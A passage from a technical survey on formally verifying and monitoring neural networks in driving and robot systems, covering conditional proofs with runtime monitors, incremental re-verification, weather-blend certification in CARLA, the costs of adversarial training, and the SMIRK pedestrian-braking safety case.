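With a plain box, the proof holds only if the limit on n₂ is below 1.0, which restricts how far the false alarm rate can be reduced. Suppose that in 10,000 ordinary frames, n₂ exceeds 0.8 in 60 frames, 1.0 in 25 and 1.2 in 5. The original box then has a false alarm rate of 0.6%. The wide box reduces it to 0.05%, but the proof no longer holds. With the limit just under 1.0, the proof holds and the rate is about 0.25%, or one false alarm every 13 seconds at 30 frames a second. Reducing the rate further while keeping the proof would require a different shape of set or a different network.

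In the last row, limiting the difference between the two neurons removes the point that made the proof fail, n₁ = 0.4 and n₂ = 1.2. If the neurons tend to rise and fall together, there may be no real image that produces this point. Cheng and colleagues found that plain boxes were often too loose for a meaningful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. The monitor has to check these limits too, and each one may cause more false alarms.

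Their study gives no alarm rate. The race-track monitor in the previous section raised fewer false alarms after Cheng widened it, but there was no proof about the driving network for the wider set to invalidate. Neither study shows how low the alarm rate can go before a proof fails.

### Results on the Audi network

The training data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and with the car in different lanes. Cheng and colleagues proved, under the monitored assumption, that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road.

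They suspect that the second attempt failed mainly because of limitations in the network, but the set S may still have been too loose, or the property too strict. On a gentle bend the correct waypoint is almost straight ahead, so the answer depends on what the people labelling the images count as a bend. A failed proof of this kind produces a list of values at the cut rather than an image, so it doesn't show that the network would ever make the mistake on a road.

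The property they did prove is modest, because it rules out only the gross failure of steering far left on a right bend and still allows many errors that could take a car out of its lane. Cheng and colleagues also don't report the recogniser's accuracy or γ, so the experiment shows that such a proof is feasible but not how often its guarantee would apply.

Cheng and colleagues couldn't train a useful recogniser for some properties. When they tried to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes from the late layers, the result was little better than a coin flip. They explain that a network trained to produce a waypoint discards information that the waypoint doesn't need. If the late layers contain no information about neighbouring vehicles, the waypoint can't depend on those vehicles, and they expect that more data or an adversarial search could then reveal an unsafe output. Cutting the network earlier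 might preserve the information, but it would leave more layers to verify and usually more values to monitor.

### A toolkit for the surrounding evidence

For the proof, the researchers adapted *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), an open-source toolkit for producing safety-case evidence. Its tools cover data collection, training, testing and operation, and include a verifier and the on-off activation monitor from the previous section. A proprietary version was also used to analyze Audi's highway component, which drives at level 3, meaning that the car drives itself under set conditions but a person must take over on request.

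One of the tools checks how varied the training data are, which matters here because the data determine the set S. If the data contain no night driving, the monitor may raise an alarm on every night drive. The toolkit's example uses weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface as categories, which allow 72 combinations. Six sample photographs cover 8.3% of them. With 40 categories, covering every combination would take at least a trillion examples, so the tool counts pairs of conditions instead, such as rain at night. The six photographs cover 32 of the 57 possible pairs, and the tool suggests which conditions to record next.

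Another network chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. Its inputs are the lane boundaries and ten slots for the positions of vehicles found by a separate detector. If the detector finds only eight vehicles, the network must never choose slot nine or ten. An engineer can write "slots nine and ten are empty" directly as a condition on the inputs, so this proof needs no recogniser. However, the proof can't show whether the detector missed a vehicle.

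### Reusing the proof after an update

Driving will eventually produce values outside S. If engineers decide such a scene belongs to normal operation, they can enlarge S, but the old proof doesn't cover the new part. They may also retrain the network slightly, which changes the function the verifier analysed. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, look for ways to avoid repeating the whole proof.

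A layer-by-layer proof stores a set of possible values for each layer, S₁, S₂ and so on, and shows that the last set contains only safe outputs. If the input set grows but the second layer's values still lie inside S₂, the existing proof covers all later layers, so a verifier has to check only the first two.

Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a second-layer neuron that interval arithmetic bounds by 12. This bound is loose enough to still hold when the inputs can go up to 1.1, so the old proof still applies. An exact calculation puts the neuron's maximum over the larger range at 6.2. Interval arithmetic alone could not confirm that the neuron stays below 12, because its own bound rises to 12.4.

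Another shortcut uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If no new input is more than 0.02 from the old set and the constant is 100, the output can move by at most 2. An output range of [1, 8] then widens to at most [−1, 10], which is still safe if the permitted range is [−10, 10].

For a retrained network, the verifier can test separately whether each new layer still maps the old set before it into the old set after it. These checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If one fails, the verifier enlarges the set at that layer and carries it forward until it fits inside an old set again. If it never fits, the whole network needs a new proof.

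Cheng and Yan tested this on a car at one-tenth scale that followed a lane using a network with a single output, the horizontal position of the next waypoint in the image. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, with a box that covered the recorded values plus some extra room. They then drove the car, and whenever a frame's values left the box, they recorded the larger range for a second proof. They also retrained the network several times while keeping the convolutional layers fixed. Each figure below is a share of the time that the original proof took:

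| Change | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger set | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Retrained network | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

The safety property held in every case. The retraining figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so they measure waiting time rather than total computation. Keeping the convolutional layers fixed also made the task easier. If those layers change, the values at the cut change too, and engineers would have to rebuild the set from the training images. In the Audi method, they would also have to check or retrain the recogniser.

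Later work reuses other parts of a proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) records how branch and bound divided the earlier problem and starts from those divisions when verifying the updated network. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) reuses earlier divisions and bounds while a system is running, and reports speedups of up to 100 times.

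Even if the proof is easy to redo for a larger set, someone still has to look at the frame that caused the alarm before the set is enlarged, because the new proof covers only the chosen property. In the two-neuron example, a frame with n₂ = 0.95 would pass, since the proof holds for any limit below 1.0. If engineers add that frame, the monitor won't flag similar ones, even if the network handles the original scene badly in some other way.

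### Proving the assumption instead of monitoring it

More recent work also cuts networks into parts but proves the assumption at each cut. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) aim to reduce the memory a verifier needs on deep networks. Their program, CoVeNN, bounds the output of the first part and uses those bounds as the input set for the next.

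In CoVeNN's small example, the first part of the network has two outputs, initially bounded by [−5, 5] and [−10, 10]. The second part's property fails on a box that large. CoVeNN samples some inputs and finds outputs only within [−2, 2] and [−4, 4], so it tries intermediate bounds of [−3, 3] and [−5, 5]. The verifier can't confirm these, but the attempt proves bounds of [−4, 4] and [−7, 7], and the second part's property holds on that box. As in the two-neuron example, the result depends on how tight the set at the cut is, but CoVeNN accepts a tighter set only after proving that no permitted input produces a value outside it.

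Duong and colleagues tested 140 robustness properties on seven networks, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. With NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier, CoVeNN proved 95 of them, while NeuralSAT alone proved 14 and α,β-CROWN proved 11. On the deepest network, with 110 layers, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties and the other two tools proved none.

This approach needs no monitor at the cut, but it requires an explicitly defined input set. Each of the 140 properties concerns small changes around one chosen input. CoVeNN could therefore prove local robustness for deeper driving networks than before, but it offers no way to describe every image of a road that bends right. To cover all such images, Cheng and colleagues had to rely on an assumption that the car checks as it drives.

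### Where robust training could help

Robust training might make the conditional proof easier. If it made the layers before the cut less sensitive, small changes in light or noise would produce a narrower range of values there, and a monitor using a tight set would raise fewer false alarms. If it made the layers after the cut less sensitive, the proof could tolerate a wider set. In the two-neuron example, suppose training reduced the weight on n₂ from 1 to 0.8. With n₂ up to 1.2, the lowest steering value on a detected bend would be 0.8 − 0.96 = −0.16, and the proof would hold for the wide box.

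*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) presents a training method suited to the second purpose. It lets each value at a chosen late layer vary by up to κ, computes bounds on the output by interval arithmetic, and penalises any part of the range that lies too far from the label. Suppose the correct position is pixel 300 with a tolerance of 10, so outputs from 290 to 310 are acceptable. If the bounds run from 285 to 312, they overshoot by 5 and 2 pixels, and the loss is the square of the average overshoot, 3.5. In practice, the loss never reaches zero on all the training data, but if it did, any image whose values at that layer were within κ of a training image's would give an output within the tolerance.

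The test networks located the centre of the car's lane in road photographs from TuSimple, a public lane-detection dataset. Cheng trained 20 networks in the ordinary way, gave the best six further robust training, and measured how strong a simple one-step attack had to be to move a perfect prediction by 80 pixels. Robust training raised the required strength on many images for some networks but changed it little for others. Average performance on undisturbed images stayed about the same.

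This experiment measured resistance to attack. Cheng does not report the ranges at a cut layer or an attempt at a conditional proof, and nobody appears to have published such a measurement since.

The width of the ranges alone would be a misleading measure. Dividing every value at the cut by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten makes the ranges a tenth as wide without changing the outputs. Much of the width also comes from real differences between scenes, such as left and right bends, which the network must distinguish. A fair test would train the same network with and without robust training, find the widest set on which the property can still be proved for each version, and compare the resulting false alarm rates on ordinary drives.

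## Camera-based steering networks in fog, at night and in low sun

The proof for the Audi network needed a monitor because nobody could exactly define the set of all images of a right bend. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) chose a set they could define. They take two simulated images from the same spot on a road, one in clear weather and one in fog, and compute how much a network's steering can change across the images between them. Their study combines formal verification with training on degraded images but has no runtime monitor.

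### Two roads and four networks

All the driving takes place in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The car drives a highway loop in both directions and a 2.3-kilometre lap of an urban arterial road with tighter corners. A conventional program steers through the arterial's two intersections, and the results exclude this part of the driving. The car, a simulated Tesla Model 3, has a single front camera. The network only steers, while a separate controller holds the speed at 8.94 m/s (20 mph), even on the highway.

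To keep verification manageable, the researchers verify only small student networks trained from a larger teacher network. The teacher has about 107,000 ReLU units and first learns to imitate a program that steers towards a point ahead on a known path. It then drives the route itself, and whenever it drifts, the program supplies the steering that would have brought the car back. The researchers add these examples to the training data and repeat the cycle until the teacher stays in its lane. They train the students in similar rounds.

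Each road has two students. The *clear-trained* network saw only clear images, and the *mixed-trained* network saw clear, fog, night and low-sun images.

| Road | Network | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear-trained | 5,152 |
| Highway | Mixed-trained | 15,456 |
| Arterial | Clear-trained | 50,944 |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | 101,888 |

The mixed-trained networks are also wider, so comparing them with the others doesn't isolate the effect of the training images. All four networks have only five layers. A deeper network with the same number of units gave bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide, so the researchers added capacity by widening the layers.

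### Weather as a single number

At each of many positions along the route, the simulator produces a clear image and an image in the chosen condition from exactly the same camera position. The perturbation set is the family of blends

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The parameter s sets the strength of the condition, from a clear image at s = 0 to full strength at s = 1. Night changes many pixels by far more than any ε in the earlier sections, but s is the only unknown in the verification problem.

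Testing only the two ends of the range isn't enough, because a network's output can rise and fall in between. For example, a steering deviation of 2·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5) is 0 at both s = 0 and s = 1 but reaches 1 at s = 0.5.

Ghalan and colleagues use CROWN, the basic form of the linear bound propagation in α,β-CROWN. They split the range of s into 16 pieces, bound each piece separately and take the worst result. With four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the permitted deviation. A more elaborate version of CROWN took far longer and improved the bounds very little.

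They first tried three other ways to represent bad weather. A physical formula for fog produced convincing images, but the network reacted to them much more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. Real photographs of the same place in clear and bad weather came from separate drives, so the viewpoint and scene also differed. Rain in CARLA has a random element, which a blend of two fixed images can't represent.

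Blending has a drawback of its own, because a half-strength blend is not the same as thinner fog. In the standard formula, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object at distance d is e^(−βd), where β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.1 per metre for the full condition, the shares are:

| Image | Road surface 10 m ahead | Road surface 40 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full fog | 37% | 2% |
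| Blend at s = 0.5 | 68% | 51% |
| Real fog of half the density | 61% | 14% |

The distant road is much easier to see in the blend than in real fog of half the density. A proof about every blend therefore doesn't cover every thinner fog, even in the simulator.

### How much steering error the lane allows

The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m to spare on each side.

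The next step is to work out how large a steering error uses up that space. At speed v, a car with wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) and a small steering angle δ turns at a rate of about vδ/L. A constant steering error Δδ therefore produces a heading error of vΔδt/L after t seconds. The car drifts sideways at v times its heading error, so after T seconds the sideways offset is

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

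Setting y to 0.668 m and solving for Δδ, with v = 8.9408 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, gives

Δδ = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (8.9408² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84°.

The network expresses steering as a fraction of its 70° limit, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

The lane, the car and the speed are measured or set, but the horizon T = 1.85 s is fitted. It stands for how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose it from the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, then used the same value on the arterial. The highway results are therefore not an independent test of the tolerance. They don't depend on the exact value of T, however, because every highway verdict stays the same across a range of horizons whose longest value is 1.7 times its shortest.

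### From single images to a whole lap

A large deviation in one frame does little harm if the next frames reverse it. When Ghalan and colleagues judged each network by its worst frame, they rejected networks that drove well. They therefore average the deviation over all positions on the lap and certify the network if this average can't exceed the tolerance in either direction.

The proof lets each position have its own strength s. Ten strengths at each of the arterial's 133 positions would give 10¹³³ combinations to test. The verifier can skip them because the largest possible average deviation is the average of the largest deviations at each position. Sixteen pieces at each position make 2,128 small calculations, which take a few minutes on one graphics processor.

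The deviation is measured from the network's own steering on the clear image, not from the correct steering. A network that ignored the camera and always steered straight ahead would have no deviation in any weather. So the proof is useful only for networks that drive well in clear conditions, which Ghalan and colleagues check first.

### What driving and verification found

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The table gives its largest distance from the lane centre, converted to metres, and the verification result. Clear images have no verification result because they are the reference.

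| Road and network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | 0.42 m | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

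The driving and verification results matched in ten of the twelve cases with a verdict. In the other two, the network drove safely but the verifier didn't certify it, which is a safer error than certifying a network that drives unsafely. Training on all four conditions made a large difference on the highway, where the network trained only on clear conditions failed at night and in low sun.

On the arterial, the mixed-trained network was not certified at night, even though it had plenty of room to spare, but it was certified in low sun, where it used all 0.67 m of the available room.

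### Failures at intermediate strengths

The next table shows the four most informative arterial cases. Each figure is the average deviation divided by the tolerance, so the network passes if the figure is between −1 and 1.

| Network and condition | At full strength | Worst single strength | Strength varying along the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 | – |
| Clear-trained, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 | – |
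| Mixed-trained, fog | Within tolerance | Within tolerance | 1.179 |
| Mixed-trained, night | Within tolerance | Within tolerance | −1.210 |

The clear-trained network left the lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues would have certified it for both conditions if they had checked only the full-strength images. They correctly did not certify it because checking the whole family of images revealed larger deviations at intermediate strengths.

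They attribute the failures to these intermediate strengths, but the car drove in fog and low sun at full strength, where the average deviation was within tolerance. They leave driving at s = 0.41 and 0.60 for future work. The clear-trained network also failed in low sun on the highway, although the average deviation there was within tolerance at every strength. So in three of the five failures, the average deviation at the strength the car met would not have predicted that it would leave the lane.

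One possible reason is that averaging over a lap can hide a local error. The verified positions are about 14 m apart. A deviation of five times the tolerance at 13 positions in a row could push the car out of its lane within a second, yet it would add only 0.49 to the average over 133 positions. Errors to the left and right cancel, even on different bends. A drifting car also sees the road from positions that the verifier never checked. CROWN's bound on the average is sound, but inferring from it that the car will stay in its lane is an engineering judgement.

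The deviation of 1.01 in fog is also very sensitive to the fitted horizon, and would fall within the tolerance at 1.84 s instead of 1.85 s. At 1.5 s, which Ghalan and colleagues note is a typical human reaction time to a surprise, the deviation would fall to 0.66 in fog but would still be too large in low sun, at 1.23. Their evidence for a dangerous intermediate strength is therefore much stronger for low sun than for fog.

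### A network that drives safely but isn't certified

The mixed-trained network stays within tolerance at every single strength of fog, but not if the strength can change along the road. An invented example with two positions shows how this happens:

| Strength | Deviation at position A | Deviation at position B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at both | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| 1 at both | −0.4 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
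| 0.5 at A, 1 at B | +1.6 | +1.4 | +1.5 |

A lap at either strength is fine because the two deviations partly cancel. The verifier also has to cover the case in the last row, where they add up.

In both the fog and night cases, Ghalan and colleagues found a pattern of strengths that takes the network's average deviation outside the tolerance. No sound verifier could therefore have certified either case for this set, so the missing certificates are not due to loose bounds. With a horizon of 1.5 s, however, the average deviation would be within the tolerance for both patterns.

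CARLA applies fog evenly, so no lap in the study could contain such a pattern. Real fog is patchy, and roads at night have lit and unlit stretches, but neither is likely to change every 14 m in a way that always pushes the steering to the same side. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring positions would give a more realistic set, but the positions would then depend on one another, so the verifier could no longer treat them separately.

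### How far the results reach

Only two roads and four networks went through the whole procedure. Ghalan and colleagues later trained 16 more mixed-trained networks for the arterial, using two network widths and eight random starting points. None passed a stricter driving test than the original, and all that got as far as fog failed there. Even the teacher used 70% to 77% of the spare lane width in fog. They conclude that the road itself makes the task hard. The arterial has more straight sections than the highway, but its tightest bends have a radius of only 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway.

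Speed matters even more, because the tolerance is inversely proportional to its square. At 100 km/h, the same horizon would allow a steering error of only 0.09° instead of 0.84°, so any network that deviates by more than about a tenth of the current tolerance would fail. The highway certificates therefore don't apply to a car at highway speed, even in the same simulator.

### What adversarial training costs on the road

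Training on fog and night images helped the networks in those conditions, but adversarial training against tiny pixel changes has made networks drive much worse in tests.

Lechner (2022), in *Learning Verifiable Representations*, trained networks to estimate the curvature of the road from a camera image. The training images came from summer and winter drives. He then let each network steer in VISTA, a simulator based on recorded driving data, and counted how often the car left the road in 100 runs. The adversarial training used changes of up to ε brightness levels, with ε = 0 meaning ordinary training:

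| Condition | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Winter | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 51 |
| Autumn, not in training | 1 | 30 | 40 | 61 | 85 |
| Night, not in training | 36 | 78 | 78 | 93 | 87 |

Adversarial training with ε = 1 appears to do no harm in summer and winter, but in autumn it raises the number of crashes from 1 to 30. A test in only familiar conditions would have missed this. Each column comes from a single network, so small differences between neighbouring columns may be chance, but this increase is too large to dismiss.

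These runs contained no attacks, so they don't measure any protection that adversarial training provides. Its benefits might outweigh its harms if attacks were common, but 30 crashes instead of one are hard to justify when ordinary driving is the main concern.

A broader study reached the same finding about unfamiliar conditions. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, evaluated 456 models on three tasks, using larger networks, newer designs and improved training methods. On the driving task, a network with 7.7 million weights and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, coped best with strong adversarial training. But no adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night conditions, and ordinary training gave the best driving overall.

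Their results for a robot that responds to hand gestures are more mixed. The largest vision transformer, trained with ordinary methods, classified 85.9% of new test images correctly. An improved form of adversarial training raised this to 88.9%, and raised accuracy under attack on the validation images from 20.8% to 89.7%. A smaller transformer with ordinary training did better on the test images, at 94.1%, but had almost no resistance to attack. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always reduce the accuracy of a large enough network.

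### Provable safety on a small robot

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues had earlier tested a physical robot that follows a person (*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, 2021). One network recognises the gestures that switch the robot on and off. Adversarial training with ε = 1 left the number of harmful mistakes at two over seven test scenarios, but ε = 2 raised it to 18. A single error matters more here than in steering because one misread gesture can set the robot moving, whereas a steering error can be corrected on the next frame.

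A second network chooses the robot's movement from 541 laser distance readings. It must not choose forward when there is an obstacle just ahead. The researchers used certified training for this rule, with interval bounds over all the readings that count as an obstacle, and made the definition stricter in steps:

| What counts as an obstacle | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
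| No rule (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three adjacent readings of 20 cm or less, the rest up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One reading of 20 cm or less, the rest up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One reading of 20 cm or less, the rest up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network with ordinary training handled every scenario, but an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm away. Certified training ruled this out but made the robot worse at following. Under the first two rules, the robot failed only while moving forward, in situations close to those where the rule forbids forward movement. In a later study, Lechner and Amini's group made the network about 16 times larger, which raised accuracy under the mildest rule to 78.7%, still below the 80% that seemed necessary in the robot tests.

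Unlike a limit on pixel changes, this rule describes a real hazard, and engineers could write it down because laser readings are distances. The strictest version is probably too restrictive, because it forbids moving forward even to the left or right, and a single short reading can come from something thin that the robot could steer around.

### Training with logical constraints

Another approach turns a written requirement into part of the training loss. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* on JetBot, a small camera-equipped robot car that followed a road made of Lego plates. Their network has 234,136 weights and finds the centre of the track in a 112 by 112 pixel greyscale image. Their dataset contained 385 images.

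They required that if no pixel changes by more than ε, neither coordinate of the track centre moves by more than δ. *Differentiable logic* converts such a statement into a number that training can improve. In the version they used, every part of the statement gets a truth value between 0 and 1, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. If the horizontal coordinate meets its limit with a value of 0.9 and the vertical one with 0.4, the whole statement gets 0.4, so training works on the vertical coordinate. The total loss is

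L = L_prediction + λ · L_constraint,

and the program adjusts λ during training to keep the two terms in balance. PGD searches for the pixel change that breaks the requirement most badly, and the constraint term uses the result.

The constrained network met the requirement far more often in tests, but verification failed for both this network and an ordinary one. α,β-CROWN could not handle a network with numerical outputs unless they modified the tool. Two other verifiers didn't support some of the network's operations, a third stopped with an error, and a fourth returned "unknown". A fifth tool, NNV, did produce ranges for the track centre in one image:

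| Largest pixel change | Ordinary training, horizontal | Constrained training, horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 to 107 | 8 to 107 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

The range in the second row is so wide that the centre could be anywhere in the image. Bukhari and colleagues interpret these ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive, but a stable network could produce the same ranges if the bounds were loose. The constraint term trains the network to resist the attacks that PGD finds, but unlike certified training, it does nothing to keep the network's bounds tight.

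The network's design was another obstacle, because many verifiers support neither its max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of pixels, nor its curved output function. Ghalan and colleagues avoided both by using only ReLU units and shrinking the image with larger filter steps. Their set has only one dimension, while the JetBot set has 12,544, one for each pixel. Choosing a network and a set that a verifier can handle mattered more than adding the requirement to the training.

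### What a monitor would have to detect

The CARLA proof covers particular images at particular places, so using it on a real road would mean checking its assumptions while the car drives. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) argues that one monitor for all of a proof's assumptions is hard to build, and recommends splitting them into parts that separate monitors can check. For the steering networks, the parts would be roughly these:

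| Assumption | What the car would have to detect |
|---|---|
| Speed of 8.94 m/s | Any higher speed |
| Lane 3.5 m wide, on a verified route | A narrower lane, roadworks or a different road |
| Only fog, night or low sun | Rain, snow, glare or two conditions at once |
| No stronger than the full condition | Denser fog or a darker road |
| Image lies on the blend for this position | An unfamiliar object, a dirty lens or a shifted camera |
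| Steering errors last no longer than 1.85 s | A steady drift away from the lane centre |

Speed is easy to check, and a map with accurate positioning can confirm the route. A monitor of operating conditions could check some weather conditions, but it would need to measure the density of fog as well as detect it.

The blend is the hardest assumption to check. A car in fog has no clear image from its exact position to compare with, and a stored image from an earlier drive would differ in viewpoint and traffic. Almost every real camera frame would also fail an exact test. Engineers could instead monitor the values at a late layer, as in the Audi study, but they would then need a new proof covering everything the monitor accepts, and the proof could easily fail on this larger set.

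Drift is easier to observe, provided the car can measure its position in the lane without using the same camera image. With a steering error exactly at the tolerance, the car is 0.2 m off centre after one second and crosses the line 0.85 seconds later. But an alarm set at 0.2 m would have sounded needlessly in eight of the eleven CARLA cases where the car stayed in its lane. Raising the limit to 0.45 m would reduce the false alarms to two of those cases, but would leave the car only a third of a second to react.

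## Pedestrian detection for automatic emergency braking

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, built by Swedish companies and researchers to run only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code, its training images and a complete safety case for its neural networks. SMIRK has a runtime monitor, but its designers do not describe any robust training and did not formally verify the detector.

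### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK uses radar and a single camera:

1. The radar detects an object, and a program calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If the network finds one, the monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
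4. A few simple rules check that the result makes physical sense. A pedestrian in mid-air fails this check.
5. If nothing has failed, the car brakes at full power.

The detector is YOLOv5s, a standard open-source network with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights. It predicts boxes around objects in a single pass over the image and gives each box a confidence score. SMIRK accepts a box if its score reaches 0.448, a threshold the developers chose to limit false detections.

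The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture, in this case to 1,024 numbers (about 3% of the original size), and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor raises an alarm if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. The developers first gave it the whole camera image, but a strange object on the road changed the error too little to stand out. They now give it only the contents of the detected box, stretched to a fixed shape. It still couldn't reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

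When the monitor raises an alarm, SMIRK does not brake and the driver stays in control, so a false alarm can stop SMIRK from braking for a real pedestrian. Borg and colleagues chose this response because a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone but can do nothing about ghost braking, their term for a sudden stop for no reason. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter.

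### Eight pedestrians and five shapes

The operational design domain is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m range that most of the requirements specify.

The simulator supplied eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios, and five simple shapes, each in 20. Training used three adults in casual or business clothes, plus the cylinder. The final tests used a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training. Engineers who had not worked on the detector led these tests.

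The final test set has 208,884 images, but they come from only 1,888 scenarios, and consecutive frames look alike. The scenes are also nearly empty because they contain only what a script places there. The detector never had to tell a pedestrian from a road sign, a tree or a dog. Borg and colleagues name this lack of variety as a main limitation of simulated data.

### Requirements and results

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
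|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The rates in the first two rows are calculated over all images, including those without a pedestrian. In images with a pedestrian within 80 m, the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians, and 98.0% remained after the monitor's check. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, where the requirements allow 50 cm, and the detector took at most 52 milliseconds per image, where they allow 100.

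The fourth row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the results section applies a limit of 3%. With the monitor on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, and SMIRK met it only because the monitor rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining false detections were poorly fitting boxes around distant children. A box counts as false if it overlaps the true box too little, even if it contains part of a real person, so braking would have been correct in those cases.

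### Whom the monitor rejects

Within 80 m, the monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, or nine extra misses for each false detection removed. The ratio is this high partly because 97% of the test images show a pedestrian. It would be lower on a road where most radar contacts were not pedestrians.

The extra misses are the 2,762 pedestrians, all less than 50 m from the car, that the detector found and the monitor then rejected. Of these, 2,546 were the road worker, 203 were the child and 13 were the woman. Each pedestrian figure appears in the same scenarios, so the monitor rejected the road worker in roughly 9% of his close-range images.

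Borg and colleagues report these results by sex and age, which hides the likely cause. The only man in the final test set was the road worker, and nobody in the training data dressed like him. The monitor probably worked as designed and rejected him because he looked unfamiliar. This kind of error is why Guérin and colleagues objected to judging monitors by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs. Here it could prevent emergency braking for a person on the road.

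### Tests of the whole system

Borg and colleagues then drove the simulated car through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m ahead. The car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before one of these collisions.

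The other collision happened at 15.99 m/s, with an initial speed of 16 m/s. The pedestrian was running towards the car, so they met after about a second. Hard braking would normally slow a car by several metres per second in that time, and the paper doesn't explain why this one hardly slowed.

SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with simple shapes. Repeats with random changes of up to 10% in the settings also passed. The road worker appears in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, and the car braked for him each time, so these tests did not reveal the monitor's tendency to reject him. Even if the 25 scenarios and their repeats were 50 independent random trials, 50 successes would only rule out a failure rate above about 6%.

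### The argument and its evidence

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the developers write an argument that starts from a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. The full case for SMIRK consists of 34 documents, data sets and other items. In outline, the evidence is:

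| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirements address the hazards | Workshops and a formal inspection of the documents |
| The data suit the operational design domain | Data-generation scripts, automatic checks and manual samples |
| The detector finds pedestrians | Tests on figures absent from training |
| SMIRK does not brake for other objects | The monitor and tests with simple shapes |
| SMIRK stays safe in operation | Simulated drives, the monitor and a log of known weaknesses |

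None of these claims rests on formal verification of the detector. AMLAS allows either tests or formal verification as evidence, and Borg and colleagues chose tests because they considered formal methods too immature for a network as complex as YOLOv5. They also left out deliberate attacks, which the automotive standard they followed excludes.

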